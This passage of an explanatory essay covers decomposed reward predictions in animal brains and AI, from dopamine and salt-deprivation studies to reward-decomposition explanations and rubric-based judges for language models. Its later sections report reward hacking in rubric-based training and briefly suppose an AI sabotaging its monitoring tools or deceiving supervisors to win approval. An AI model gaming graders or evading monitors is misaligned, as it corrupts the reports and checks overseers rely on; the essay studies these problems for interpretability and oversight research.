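| One prediction that any reward cancels | No drop | No drop |
| Separate predictions | No drop | Drop in firing |
| Recorded | −0.07 | −0.84 |

Early vanilla cancelled the prediction of late vanilla, but early chocolate did not, as if the chocolate were a bonus and the vanilla still to come. So the predictions that feed the dopamine neurons are specific to particular rewards. The neurons' own responses were much less specific, since early chocolate and early vanilla raised their firing by about the same amount.

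A follow-up experiment in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that dopamine neurons in rats do respond to the type of reward. The neurons fired more when extra drops arrived and also when only the flavor changed. Swapping two equally good flavors produces no error in overall value, so a signal that carried only that error would not change.

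Different flavors of milk meet much the same need. There is little evidence from individual neurons on food versus drink. *Reward Bases* identifies only one published experiment that recorded dopamine neurons while signals predicted different types of reward, and its food-versus-drink part covered 19 neurons in one monkey. Five pictures stood for different amounts of juice or banana. The monkey's two favorite rewards were the largest amounts of juice (0.9 milliliters) and banana (1.5 grams).

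Across dopamine neurons, the correlation between responses to the two favorites was close to zero. If every neuron carried the same overall error, those that responded strongly to one favorite should also have responded strongly to the other. To check whether noise could explain the result, the team pooled the trials for the two favorites, split them at random and recalculated the correlation 1,000 times. It was higher than the observed one every time. For 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value on firing depended on the type of reward, where chance alone would give about one. One neuron's firing fell below its resting rate when the picture promised the large helping of banana, as would be expected if it carried an error about liquid alone.

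But most of the neurons carried a mixture of food and drink signals, and all 19 fired more for higher value. A mixture is enough for separate learning. Suppose one neuron's signal is 0.8 of the food error plus 0.2 of the drink error, and another's is the reverse. Errors of −3 for food and +3 for drink give −1.8 in the first neuron and +1.8 in the second. These sum to zero, but a region that gets most of its input from one of the two still receives an error it can learn from. In simulation, a network with mixed signals and random, fixed connections from its dopamine neurons learned the correct separate values. But one monkey and 19 neurons are too few to settle how primates learn, as the team emphasizes.

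Two other lines of evidence support the same conclusion. In mammals, food and water infused directly into the stomach raise the steady firing of separate groups of dopamine neurons. The separation is clearer in fruit flies, whose learning center, the mushroom body, is divided into compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons and output neurons. Particular dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship or something harmful. The compartments' outputs converge downstream, where together they push the fly toward a smell or away from it. This is close to a vector-valued evaluator with late scalarization, in an animal that has no cortex. The match is imperfect because the fly's dopamine neurons also help regulate movement, arousal and sleep, according to *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*.

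### Hunger in the teaching signal

Needs affect dopamine as well as behavior. *Reward Bases* models an experiment in which rats could press one lever for food and another for sugar. The experimenters let the rats eat their fill of one of the two, then measured dopamine in part of the striatum. Dopamine rose less when the lever for that reward extended than when the other lever did. This happened on the first trial, before the rats had earned any of the unwanted reward, so they could not have learned the lower value from new, disappointing rewards.

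To explain results like this, the model multiplies each component's error by the current need for that component, $\tilde\delta_i = w_i \delta_i$, and dopamine release is the sum of these products. The weights therefore affect both how the animal evaluates its options and how it learns.

What an animal learns depends on where need enters the learning rule. Suppose a barely hungry animal, with a weight of 0.25 on food, finds 8 food in a new place and corrects its prediction by half of each error. If need scales the error, the first correction is 0.5 × 0.25 × 8 = 1, and over more trips the prediction slowly climbs to 8, the correct amount. In an older model, need scales the reward instead. The prediction then settles at 0.25 × 8 = 2, and when the animal gets hungry, it can't tell from that 2 whether the place had a lot of food or the animal had little appetite. Scaling the reward is early scalarization,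 even though the animal keeps a separate prediction for each component.

Behavioral evidence supports some effect of need on learning. Fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it more often than an equally palatable one they had encountered when full. But if need scaled the error exactly, an animal with no use for something would learn nothing about where to find it. Rats do learn about salt they don't want, and the experiment that showed this became a test case for late scalarization.

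### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge trained rats to associate two levers with different tastes. When one lever slid out of the wall, the rat got a pleasant sugar solution straight into its mouth. When the other did, the rat got a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea, which rats find extremely unpleasant. The rats didn't need to press either lever, but they came to approach the sugar lever and avoid the salt lever.

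The experimenters then injected the rats with aldosterone, a hormone that helps regulate salt, and furosemide, a drug that makes the body lose salt. Together these mimic a severe lack of salt, which the rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went to it at once, although they had never enjoyed the taste of that solution.

A rat that stored only the overall value of each lever could not have done this. Its stored value for the salt lever would have stayed strongly negative until it tasted the salt in its new condition and found it better than expected. Treating the need as part of the state would not have helped, because the rat would have had to learn from earlier experience of the need, and these rats had none.

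Stored predictions explain the result if the weights are applied when the rat chooses. Suppose the salt lever predicts 10 units of salt. With a weight of −1 on salt, the lever is worth −10, and the rat avoids it. The injection changes the weight to +1, so the lever is now worth 10, though the prediction hasn't changed. *Reward Bases* reproduces the rats' behavior this way, assuming that rats are born with a dedicated prediction for salt because salt matters to the body.

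The rats can't have learned the weight from needing salt either. The mechanism that converts a lack of salt into a positive weight must have existed before they first lacked it, so evolution probably supplied at least part of the scalarization function.

The rats could instead have planned, using the knowledge that the lever means salt and that salt is now good. They could also have learned which events tend to follow the lever and then valued those events afresh, as an agent with successor features does. *Reward Bases* questions both explanations because researchers usually place such computations in the cortex, and flies adjust to their needs without one. The fly evidence shows that a simpler mechanism is possible, but rats do have a cortex. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) also found that rats' dopamine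 neurons respond to cues never paired with a reward if the rats can infer that a reward will follow. Inferred values therefore reach the same neurons as learned ones, so an immediate change in the dopamine response doesn't rule out planning.

All of these explanations assume that the rat keeps a prediction of salt separate from how good or bad salt was at the time. They differ over whether the rat looks up that prediction or works it out. The experiment can't distinguish them because the salt arrived whatever the rat did, so no later decision came between the lever and the taste. The animal at the gate would be a better test, because its stored predictions undervalue the gate and a planner would not. Robinson and Berridge's rats also only had to approach or avoid one lever, so the result is better evidence of how they valued a cue than of how they chose between options.

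### A value signal in the cortex

The best-known evidence about choice itself comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported on monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is as likely to take one drop of the first juice as three drops of the second, one drop of the first is worth three of the second to that monkey. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of the chosen juice on this scale, whichever juice it was. Others tracked the value of only one of the juices on offer. So the same area seems to represent both the separate values of the juices and a common scale for comparing them.

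In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher pooled 13 human brain-imaging studies and concluded that one region, which overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex and the area beside it, represents the values of different kinds of reward on a common scale. This would be a proximal currency in Spurrett's sense, an internal scale that the agent uses to choose.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain uses such a scale by default. They use "value" to mean a single number that belongs to an option itself, whatever the alternatives, and can be compared with the value of any other good. They accept that the brain can compute such values when it needs to. But choosing between an orange and a car doesn't require them, because a thirsty person wants the orange and a person with somewhere to go wants the car. When options are close, people often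 do badly at comparisons that a common currency should make easy. Someone may spend so long picking a brand of tuna that the time is worth far more than the money saved.

Part of their argument concerns behavior. In a well-known puzzle, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2^{n-1}$ dollars if that happens on toss $n$. Each possible $n$ adds $0.5^n \times 2^{n-1} = 0.5$ dollars to the average, so the average is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Rules of thumb fit people's choices better than the traditional explanation that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. For that explanation to fit what people pay, the value of money has to level off so fast that the same curve fails for other choices. One rule of thumb, the priority heuristic, compares options on one dimension and moves to the next only if the first doesn't settle the matter, like the priority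 rules with a tolerance that can make an animal's choices go in a loop.

People's preferences also depend on how they are asked. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, give the example of a 90% chance of $8 and a 50% chance of $16. People tend to choose the first when offered both together, but they tend to put a higher price on the second when asked to price each separately. If both answers came from one internal scale of value, they should agree.

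The recordings are also hard to interpret. A neuron whose firing rises with value may instead reflect something that rises along with value, such as attention or how vigorously the animal is about to move. The firing also depends on context, because neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex adjust their sensitivity to the range of values in the current set of trials. If a neuron's full range is 20 spikes per second, one drop might produce 5 when the best offer is four drops and 10 when the best offer is two. The firing rate for one drop therefore varies, but it still ranks the drop correctly against the other current offers, which is enough to choose between them.

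Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains often learn directly which action to favor, without computing a value for each option. This weakens the case for a common scale at the moment of choice, but learning still requires one number for how well things went. Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning models require some common currency for rewards, though not one with all the properties economists expect. An animal that chose only in this way would combine its components early. It would also have avoided the salt lever until it learned otherwise, so rats can't choose only in this way.

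Choices may not happen in the orbitofrontal cortex. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals can choose without it when they have experienced the values directly. They favor the view that it represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict outcomes, including value.

### Considering one option at a time

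Even where the brain has value signals, it may not represent the values of different options at the same time for comparison. *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) draws on two sets of monkey recordings in which orbitofrontal neurons mostly represented one option at a time. In one, the neurons' activity followed the value of the option the monkey was attending to, minus roughly the value of earlier options. In the other, decoding the neurons' activity with a computer program showed that the signals for two options alternated, with one weak when the other was strong.

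Herd and colleagues built a neural network that works this way. One part proposes a plan, an optional second part predicts what it would lead to, and a third accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the network proposes another plan. With practice the proposals get better, so the network considers fewer of them and decides faster, which resembles forming a habit. A version that proposed plans at random learned more slowly but did better on new combinations of situation and goal, because it could not rely on habit.

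Animals also seem to pursue competing needs in turn. In 2023, Ethan Richman and colleagues gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a free choice between food and water at equal distances. The mice made runs of choices of one kind, then switched at unpredictable moments, whereas an animal that always chose its greater need would soon alternate between the two. Neurons across much of the brain carried the current goal, which the team modeled as a state that drifts at random over a landscape shaped by the animal's needs. A weighted sum could still set the shape of that landscape, but it wouldn't determine the mouse's next choice alone, because that choice also depends on where the state is.

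### Byrnes's scorecard

Byrnes has a theory of how this fits together in people and other mammals, which he describes as his own belief, not the consensus of neuroscientists. In his theory, the cortex settles on a thought, such as a plan or a memory. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors, mostly in and around the striatum, then grade the thought. Each has learned to predict how likely the thought is to lead to one particular result, such as a sweet taste, pain, goosebumps or the release of a stress hormone. Byrnes calls the list of predictions a scorecard.

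The list goes to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where mostly innate circuits combine it with other information, such as hunger, into a single signal that Byrnes calls valence. If valence is strongly positive, the thought stays and can start to control the muscles. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and comes up with another. For example, someone might think of going to the gym, then of going to the café, and keep whichever thought has the higher valence.

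Genes can't contain instructions about cafés, because what a person knows about cafés is learned, and the pattern of neurons that represents one differs from person to person. But genes can build a circuit that responds to a scorecard line meaning "sweet taste soon". The predictors let such circuits respond to learned thoughts by translating those thoughts into the scorecard's fixed list of lines.

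One of the predictors estimates valence from experience. Hardwired circuits usually use this estimate, but they override it in two kinds of case. In the first, other entries on the scorecard are evidence against the estimate. For the salt-deprived rats, the learned estimate for the salt lever is negative, but another entry predicts the taste of salt, and circuits that detect the lack of salt make the final valence positive. In the second, the circuits use information from sights, tastes and pains that the brainstem processes directly. For example, the sight of a slithering snake can lead the circuits to reject a plan that the learned estimate favored.

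The difference between the verdict and the guess is the dopamine signal, which trains both the guess and the cortex. As in Byrnes's vector critic, each of the other predictors learns from its own errors. If the agent expected a large meal from a plan and no meal came, the error corrects the food prediction.

Besides contributing to a weighted total, a single prediction can have an effect of its own that the total would not produce. The thought of kittens shivering in cold rain can bring tears because a predictor has learned that such thoughts go with crying, and its output goes directly to the circuits for crying. A person can't cry just by deciding to, but can by thinking of the kittens.

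The salt experiment fits Byrnes's model well, especially the hardwired verdict, since the rats responded correctly the first time they felt the need for salt. But *Reward Bases* also fits the result, with the need scaling signals inside the striatum and no verdict from the brainstem. The recordings of one option at a time fit both Byrnes's sequence of thoughts and Herd and colleagues' network, where options are accepted or rejected in the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. None of these experiments tests where everything converges, which is the distinctive part of Byrnes's model.

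### Choosing without a decider

Other researchers doubt that there is any such place. A circuit can settle on one option through competition, without a separate part that compares them. *Mechanisms of competitive selection* (Mysore and Kothari, 2020) describes a framework in which each option has its own group of neurons, and each group inhibits the others in proportion to its own strength. The strongest group suppresses the rest, which weakens their inhibition of it, until only one group is active. This requires the groups' strengths to be on a common scale, which the framework assumes. The strengths therefore already reflect a decision about how much hunger counts against thirst, like the bids in Humphrys's robot.

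Cisek and Pastor-Bernier object more broadly to taking economic choice as the model for all choice. An animal rarely finds two foods side by side, but it always has several possible movements. In their example, a mouse runs toward an obstacle that it could pass on the left or the right. While the obstacle is far away, the mouse can run straight ahead, which is an average of the two directions. As it gets closer, the possible directions split into two groups, and their average leads into the obstacle. The mouse has to choose a side only at that point, when it is already running.

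In a choice like this, judging the value of what lies beyond the obstacle is easy, but working out the geometry, which changes with every step, is hard. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier use this to argue for the affordance competition hypothesis, which holds that the brain prepares several movements in parallel. They also note that the circuits connecting the cortex and the striatum are much the same in mammals and birds, whose lineages separated about 310 million years ago, so these circuits probably evolved for running and fleeing long before people compared goods in shops.

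Cisek's account explains running around obstacles well, but it doesn't show that longer deliberation works the same way, and it also includes valuing the options. Byrnes and Cisek could both be right about different choices. Something like Byrnes's verdict could set the destination, and competition among movements could get the animal there.

Tom James, a cognitive neuroscientist, goes further and argues that the brain has sensory processes and motor processes but nothing between them that decides. Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, a 2026 article about his work, says he is arguing against the "sandwich model", in which a decision sits between perception and action. He compares a decision to an object's center of mass, which is useful for describing how the object moves but is not a part that pushes it. His example is a robot with a few simple modules that follows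 walls. It looks as if it has a strategy, though its designers built none into it.

The robot, like Brooks's robots, shows that behavior can look like deciding even when no part of the system decides. But following a wall doesn't require trading one need off against another, which is what the common currency is supposed to explain. James also argues that a central controller would need a smaller controller inside it, and so on without end. That regress is a problem for a controller that has to understand what it is doing, but not for a circuit that adds up a few dozen signals and compares the total with a threshold. A signal like Byrnes's valence would be a physical firing rate, as able to cause a movement as the firing of any sensory neuron, and recordings could show whether the brain has one.

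## Whether the separate predictions explain the choice

If the brain has a signal like Byrnes's valence, a recording of it would show how highly the brain rates a plan, but not why. Byrnes's 2021 essay raised the same problem for artificial agents. Suppose an advanced AI system is thinking about its own thinking, and its designers want to know whether the thought is part of a plan to sabotage their monitoring tools or of an improvement they would welcome. If the critic outputs one number, they learn only that the system rates the thought highly, which could be true in either case. With separate predictions, they could at least see, for example, whether a plan scored well because it would carry out yesterday's instruction, last week's, or both.

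Legibility in this sense means that an observer can read off which predicted consequences made an action win. For the hungry animal, the field beats the stream by 5.6 − 3.4 = 2.2, and the stored predictions split that lead into parts:

$$0.6(8-2) + 0.2(1-7) + 0.2(3-4) = 3.6 - 1.2 - 0.2 = 2.2.$$

The animal goes to the field for the food, despite getting less water and slightly less safety. An animal that stored only the total values for when it is hungry would have the same lead of 2.2 for the field, but it could not break that lead down into food, water and safety.

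### Explaining one choice

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, draw these differences as a bar chart with one bar per component. A chart with many bars is hard to read, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. To build it, they add up the components that favor the chosen action, largest first, until the sum outweighs the total of the components against it.

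Suppose an action leads by 5 on food, 4 on water and 1 on warmth, and trails by 3 on safety, 3 on effort and 1 on shade. The disadvantages total 7. Food alone doesn't outweigh them, but food and water together do, so the explanation leaves out warmth. It then lists the fewest disadvantages that make both food and water necessary. Safety and effort are enough because, without water, food's 5 would not outweigh their total of 6, so the explanation leaves out shade as well. For the field and the stream, the same procedure leaves only food weighed against water.

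Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this on agents they had trained in different ways. One agent learned by van Seijen and colleagues' method, which estimates each component's value as if all later actions would be the best ones for that component. In a grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, this agent stopped on the square below the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. The bars showed that it did so because it expected only treasure if it took the treasure, which would end the episode, but both treasure and gold if it did anything else.

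Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that such bars can mislead, and these do mislead about the future, because the agent never got the gold. But the agent always took the action with the highest sum, and the gold it wrongly expected gave pushing against the wall the highest sum. The bars therefore correctly explain why it pushed. A designer looking for a fault mostly needs to know whether the predictions produced the choice, which is a separate question from whether they are true.

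Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the component values converge to the correct ones for the best overall policy if the agent stores them in a table and every component learns about the action with the highest total value.

Their second task was to land a simulated spacecraft. It included shaping rewards, small hints that guide learning, for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Two of the agents learned to land safely, but the bars showed that these hints drove nearly all their decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Another agent's bars showed large positive predictions for penalties, which can never be positive. The researchers traced this error to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, and doubt that anyone would have noticed it in a single total.

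### Which component tips the decision

The size of a component's contribution is a poor guide to how much it affects the choice. If the field, the stream and the burrow were all 50 points safer, safety would add another 10 to each place's total when the animal is hungry and become the largest part of it, but the animal would still go to the field.

A better test is to remove a component and see whether the choice changes. Without food, the hungry animal's totals are 0.8 for the field, 2.2 for the stream and 1.8 for the burrow, so it goes to the stream. Without water or without safety, it still goes to the field. MacGlashan and colleagues adapt this idea to actions that vary continuously, such as the thrust of an engine. They call their measure influence:

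$$I_i = \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \rVert,$$

where $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, $\nabla_a$ is the slope as the action changes, and $\lambda$ is a step size. Because the total is a weighted sum, the difference between the two slopes is just the slope of $w_i Q_i$. A component that predicts the same large value for every action therefore has no influence.

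Plotting influence over time can show when an agent's priorities shift. In one run by a simulated two-legged robot, the reward for moving forward almost always had more influence than the penalty for falling. The order reversed when the robot nearly fell into a pit, and again when it got stuck and stood still to avoid falling. In the spacecraft task, MacGlashan and colleagues also found that the shaping rewards remained highly influential throughout training, which agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues saw in the bars.

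Comparing each prediction with what happened also helped. The agent's prediction of the landing bonus was flat over the last steps of an episode, when it should have been rising. The simulator gives the bonus many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the agent could not tell how near the bonus was. The predictions improved when the researchers gave the agent a count of the steps since it had stopped moving. A single total would have shown that something was wrong at the end of the episode, but not that the problem concerned landing.

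As with the stored predictions of the animal at the gate, MacGlashan and colleagues caution, all of this describes only the agent's present policy.

### What people learn from the bars

Engineers made all of these diagnoses. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether reward bars also help people who have never taken an AI course. They had 124 such people watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more, one saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected a prediction, and one saw both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

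Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither. If the explanations had no effect, a gap that large would occur in about one study in 200. With the groups pooled, people who had seen bars also described the agent better than people who had not.

The bars also revealed a fault in the agent's predictions. The agent had learned while it was still exploring, which sometimes made it attack its own side at random. It therefore predicted heavy penalties for friendly damage even when attacking enemies, though after training it never attacked a friend if it had another option. Eight participants noticed these misplaced penalties, and all eight had seen the bars.

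No group got better at predicting the agent's next move over the 14 decisions, and every group did worse than guessing when the agent did something counterintuitive. At three of the decisions, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and people with neither did best. Some of those with both complained of having too much to consider. Participants had to predict each move before they saw the bars for it, so they had to generalize from earlier choices, which takes more than understanding each choice afterward.

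Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set an easier task. They asked people which of two rewards an agent valued more, with 127 people judging agents in a driving game and 159 judging agents in Ms. Pac-Man. Reward bars helped in both games. For one driving agent, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars for randomly sampled moments were right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for people who saw videos of such moments.

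Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited this question too well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they had worked out the agents' true priorities partly from the Q-values that the bars display. So the result shows that people can read the bars correctly, which is necessary for legibility, but not how well the bars would help someone looking for an unexpected problem.

### When the parts do not add up

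Under a weighted sum, a component adds the same amount to the score whatever the other components are. Under other rules, the amount can depend on them. Suppose an animal scores a place by the smaller of its food and water values, and prefers a pond with food 6 and water 5 to a ditch with food 2 and water 1. The pond scores 5 and the ditch 1, so the pond leads by 4. Raising food from 2 to 6 adds nothing when water is 1 but adds 3 when water is 5, so food has no fixed share of that lead.

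In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains of a joint effort among its members. The same method can divide the winning option's lead in score among the separate predictions. It starts from the losing option, switches its predictions to the winner's one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each switch. Each prediction's share of the lead is its average change over all possible orders of switching.

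| Order of switching | Gain from food | Gain from water |
|---|---|---|
| Food, then water | 0 | 4 |
| Water, then food | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The shares add up to 4, as they should. For a weighted sum, every order gives the same gains, so the method returns the ordinary bars.

Calculating the shares exactly, though, requires the score of every combination of switched and unswitched components, which is 8 scores for three components and about a million for twenty. With more components, a designer would have to estimate the shares from a sample of orders. The intermediate options, such as (6, 1), may also be places that couldn't exist. The shares are easy to misread, because food's share is 1.5 but raising only the ditch's food to 6 would leave the ditch's score at 1.

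Sometimes the separate predictions cannot explain the choice because they are the same for both options. The valley, where food and water never come on the same day, has the same average yields as the meadow, which always gives both. The bar for each prediction is therefore zero, yet an animal that scores each day separately has a strong reason to choose the meadow.

Priority rules and thresholds have the opposite problem, because the choice has a simple explanation that the bars hide. An animal that requires safety of at least 4 rejects the field because the field's safety is 3. Bars showing a lead of 6 on food would suggest a close trade-off, although the animal made no trade-off.

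### Predictions that did not make the choice

Even with a weighted sum, the bars explain a choice only if the agent used those predictions to make it. Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents did, since they took the action with the highest total. In many other agents, a policy selects the action and the critic's predictions only help train it. The bars then show the consequences the critic predicts. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the link between predictions and decisions is even weaker when the policy learns directly from measured returns.

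The long-hungry animal that has become thirsty still goes to the field because its unchanged policy never proposed the stream. With the thirsty weights, the bars for the field against the stream are +1.2 for food, −3.6 for water and −0.2 for safety. Together they favor the stream, so an observer would see that something other than these predictions sent the animal to the field. While the animal was still hungry, its habit and the critic both favored the field, so the bars would have seemed to explain the choice fully even if the animal hadn't consulted them. An observer could test whether the predictions affected the choice by lowering the critic's food prediction for the field and watching whether the animal goes elsewhere.

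The names of the components also limit what an explanation can show. If an AI system rates a plan highly because it predicts its supervisors' approval, that approval might come from good work or from deceiving them, and the bar for predicted approval would look the same. Anderson and colleagues' agent had no component for its own health, so its health affected its choices only through its predictions about damage to other things. At one point when its health mattered, everyone who had only the reward bars predicted the wrong move.

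As a remedy, Byrnes has suggested giving an AI system 30,000 extra predictors, one for every word in the dictionary, each estimating whether the current thought relates to that word. He thinks that even ten million might add only 1% to the system's computation, though he says he doesn't know. The outputs would go to the programmers for testing and monitoring, and wouldn't count toward the system's choices.

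A predictor that doesn't count toward a choice can't be a reason for it. If a "sabotage" predictor of this kind gave a high output, the programmers would learn what the plan was about, which may be what they most want to know, but not why the system chose it. However, the system would gain nothing directly by fooling such a predictor. A predictor that does count can explain a choice, but training will also favor any plan that raises its output, including plans that exploit its errors. This can be a serious problem, as it has been in language model training.

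### Several scores for one answer

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Some reward models give separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness or accuracy, as well as an overall score. The separate scores need not determine the overall one. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the network turns an answer into a list of internal numbers, $f$, and computes each score separately from that list, as $r_k = w_k^\top f$. The overall score has its own weights and is not a sum of the others.

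Suppose the internal lists for two answers are (3, 1) and (3, 4). If the overall score adds the two numbers and the clarity score is just the first, the overall scores are 4 and 7, but both clarity scores are 3. The second answer wins because of its second number, which no named score measures. The paper assumes that the overall score and the combined named scores are positively correlated, but that doesn't mean the named scores cause the overall one. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) more directly examines the model's internal state to identify which qualities a prediction relied on. In its tests on six qualities, reward models often captured several of them poorly.

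A language model can also act as the judge, guided by a rubric, or list of criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that many rubrics define the criteria without specifying how to resolve conflicts between them. If one travel plan is safer and the other more concise, such a rubric doesn't settle which is better, but the judge picks one anyway. Its verdicts may agree well with people's, but it doesn't state how it weighed safety against concision, so a reader can see every criterion score and still not know why the plan won. Better reasoning helps a judge apply a rule but can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits.

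Both problems disappear if a formula combines the scores. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a judge model marks each criterion as met ($g_k = 1$) or not met ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

This is as legible as the field and the stream. What remains uncertain is whether each mark means what its criterion says.

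The marks may not be independent, because Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges mark all the criteria in one response. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded essays, including 977 Portuguese ones that each received five separate scores. When a model gave all five scores in one response, they reflected a common impression of the essay, which education researchers call a halo. Asking for each score separately halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models' halo was worse than that of trained human graders, so this is partly a limit of grading in general. But to the extent that an overall impression produces the separate scores, their sum can't explain the impression.

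Training can also make the marks less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the marks with a panel of three stronger models. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

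*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same pattern. As training went on, the rubric score kept improving while an independent measure of quality rose and then fell. The paper's remedy is to leave out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the model can't easily learn a template that satisfies the whole list.

A better judge doesn't help with criteria missing from the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 in completeness but fell by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. The panel is made up of other models, and the researchers trained only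 one model for each setting, but the two percentages are too far apart for small errors to explain.

The rubric's weighting is the likely reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to 42.5%, while the share they met of the second kind fell slightly. Designers could add more criteria against errors and padding, but listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong.
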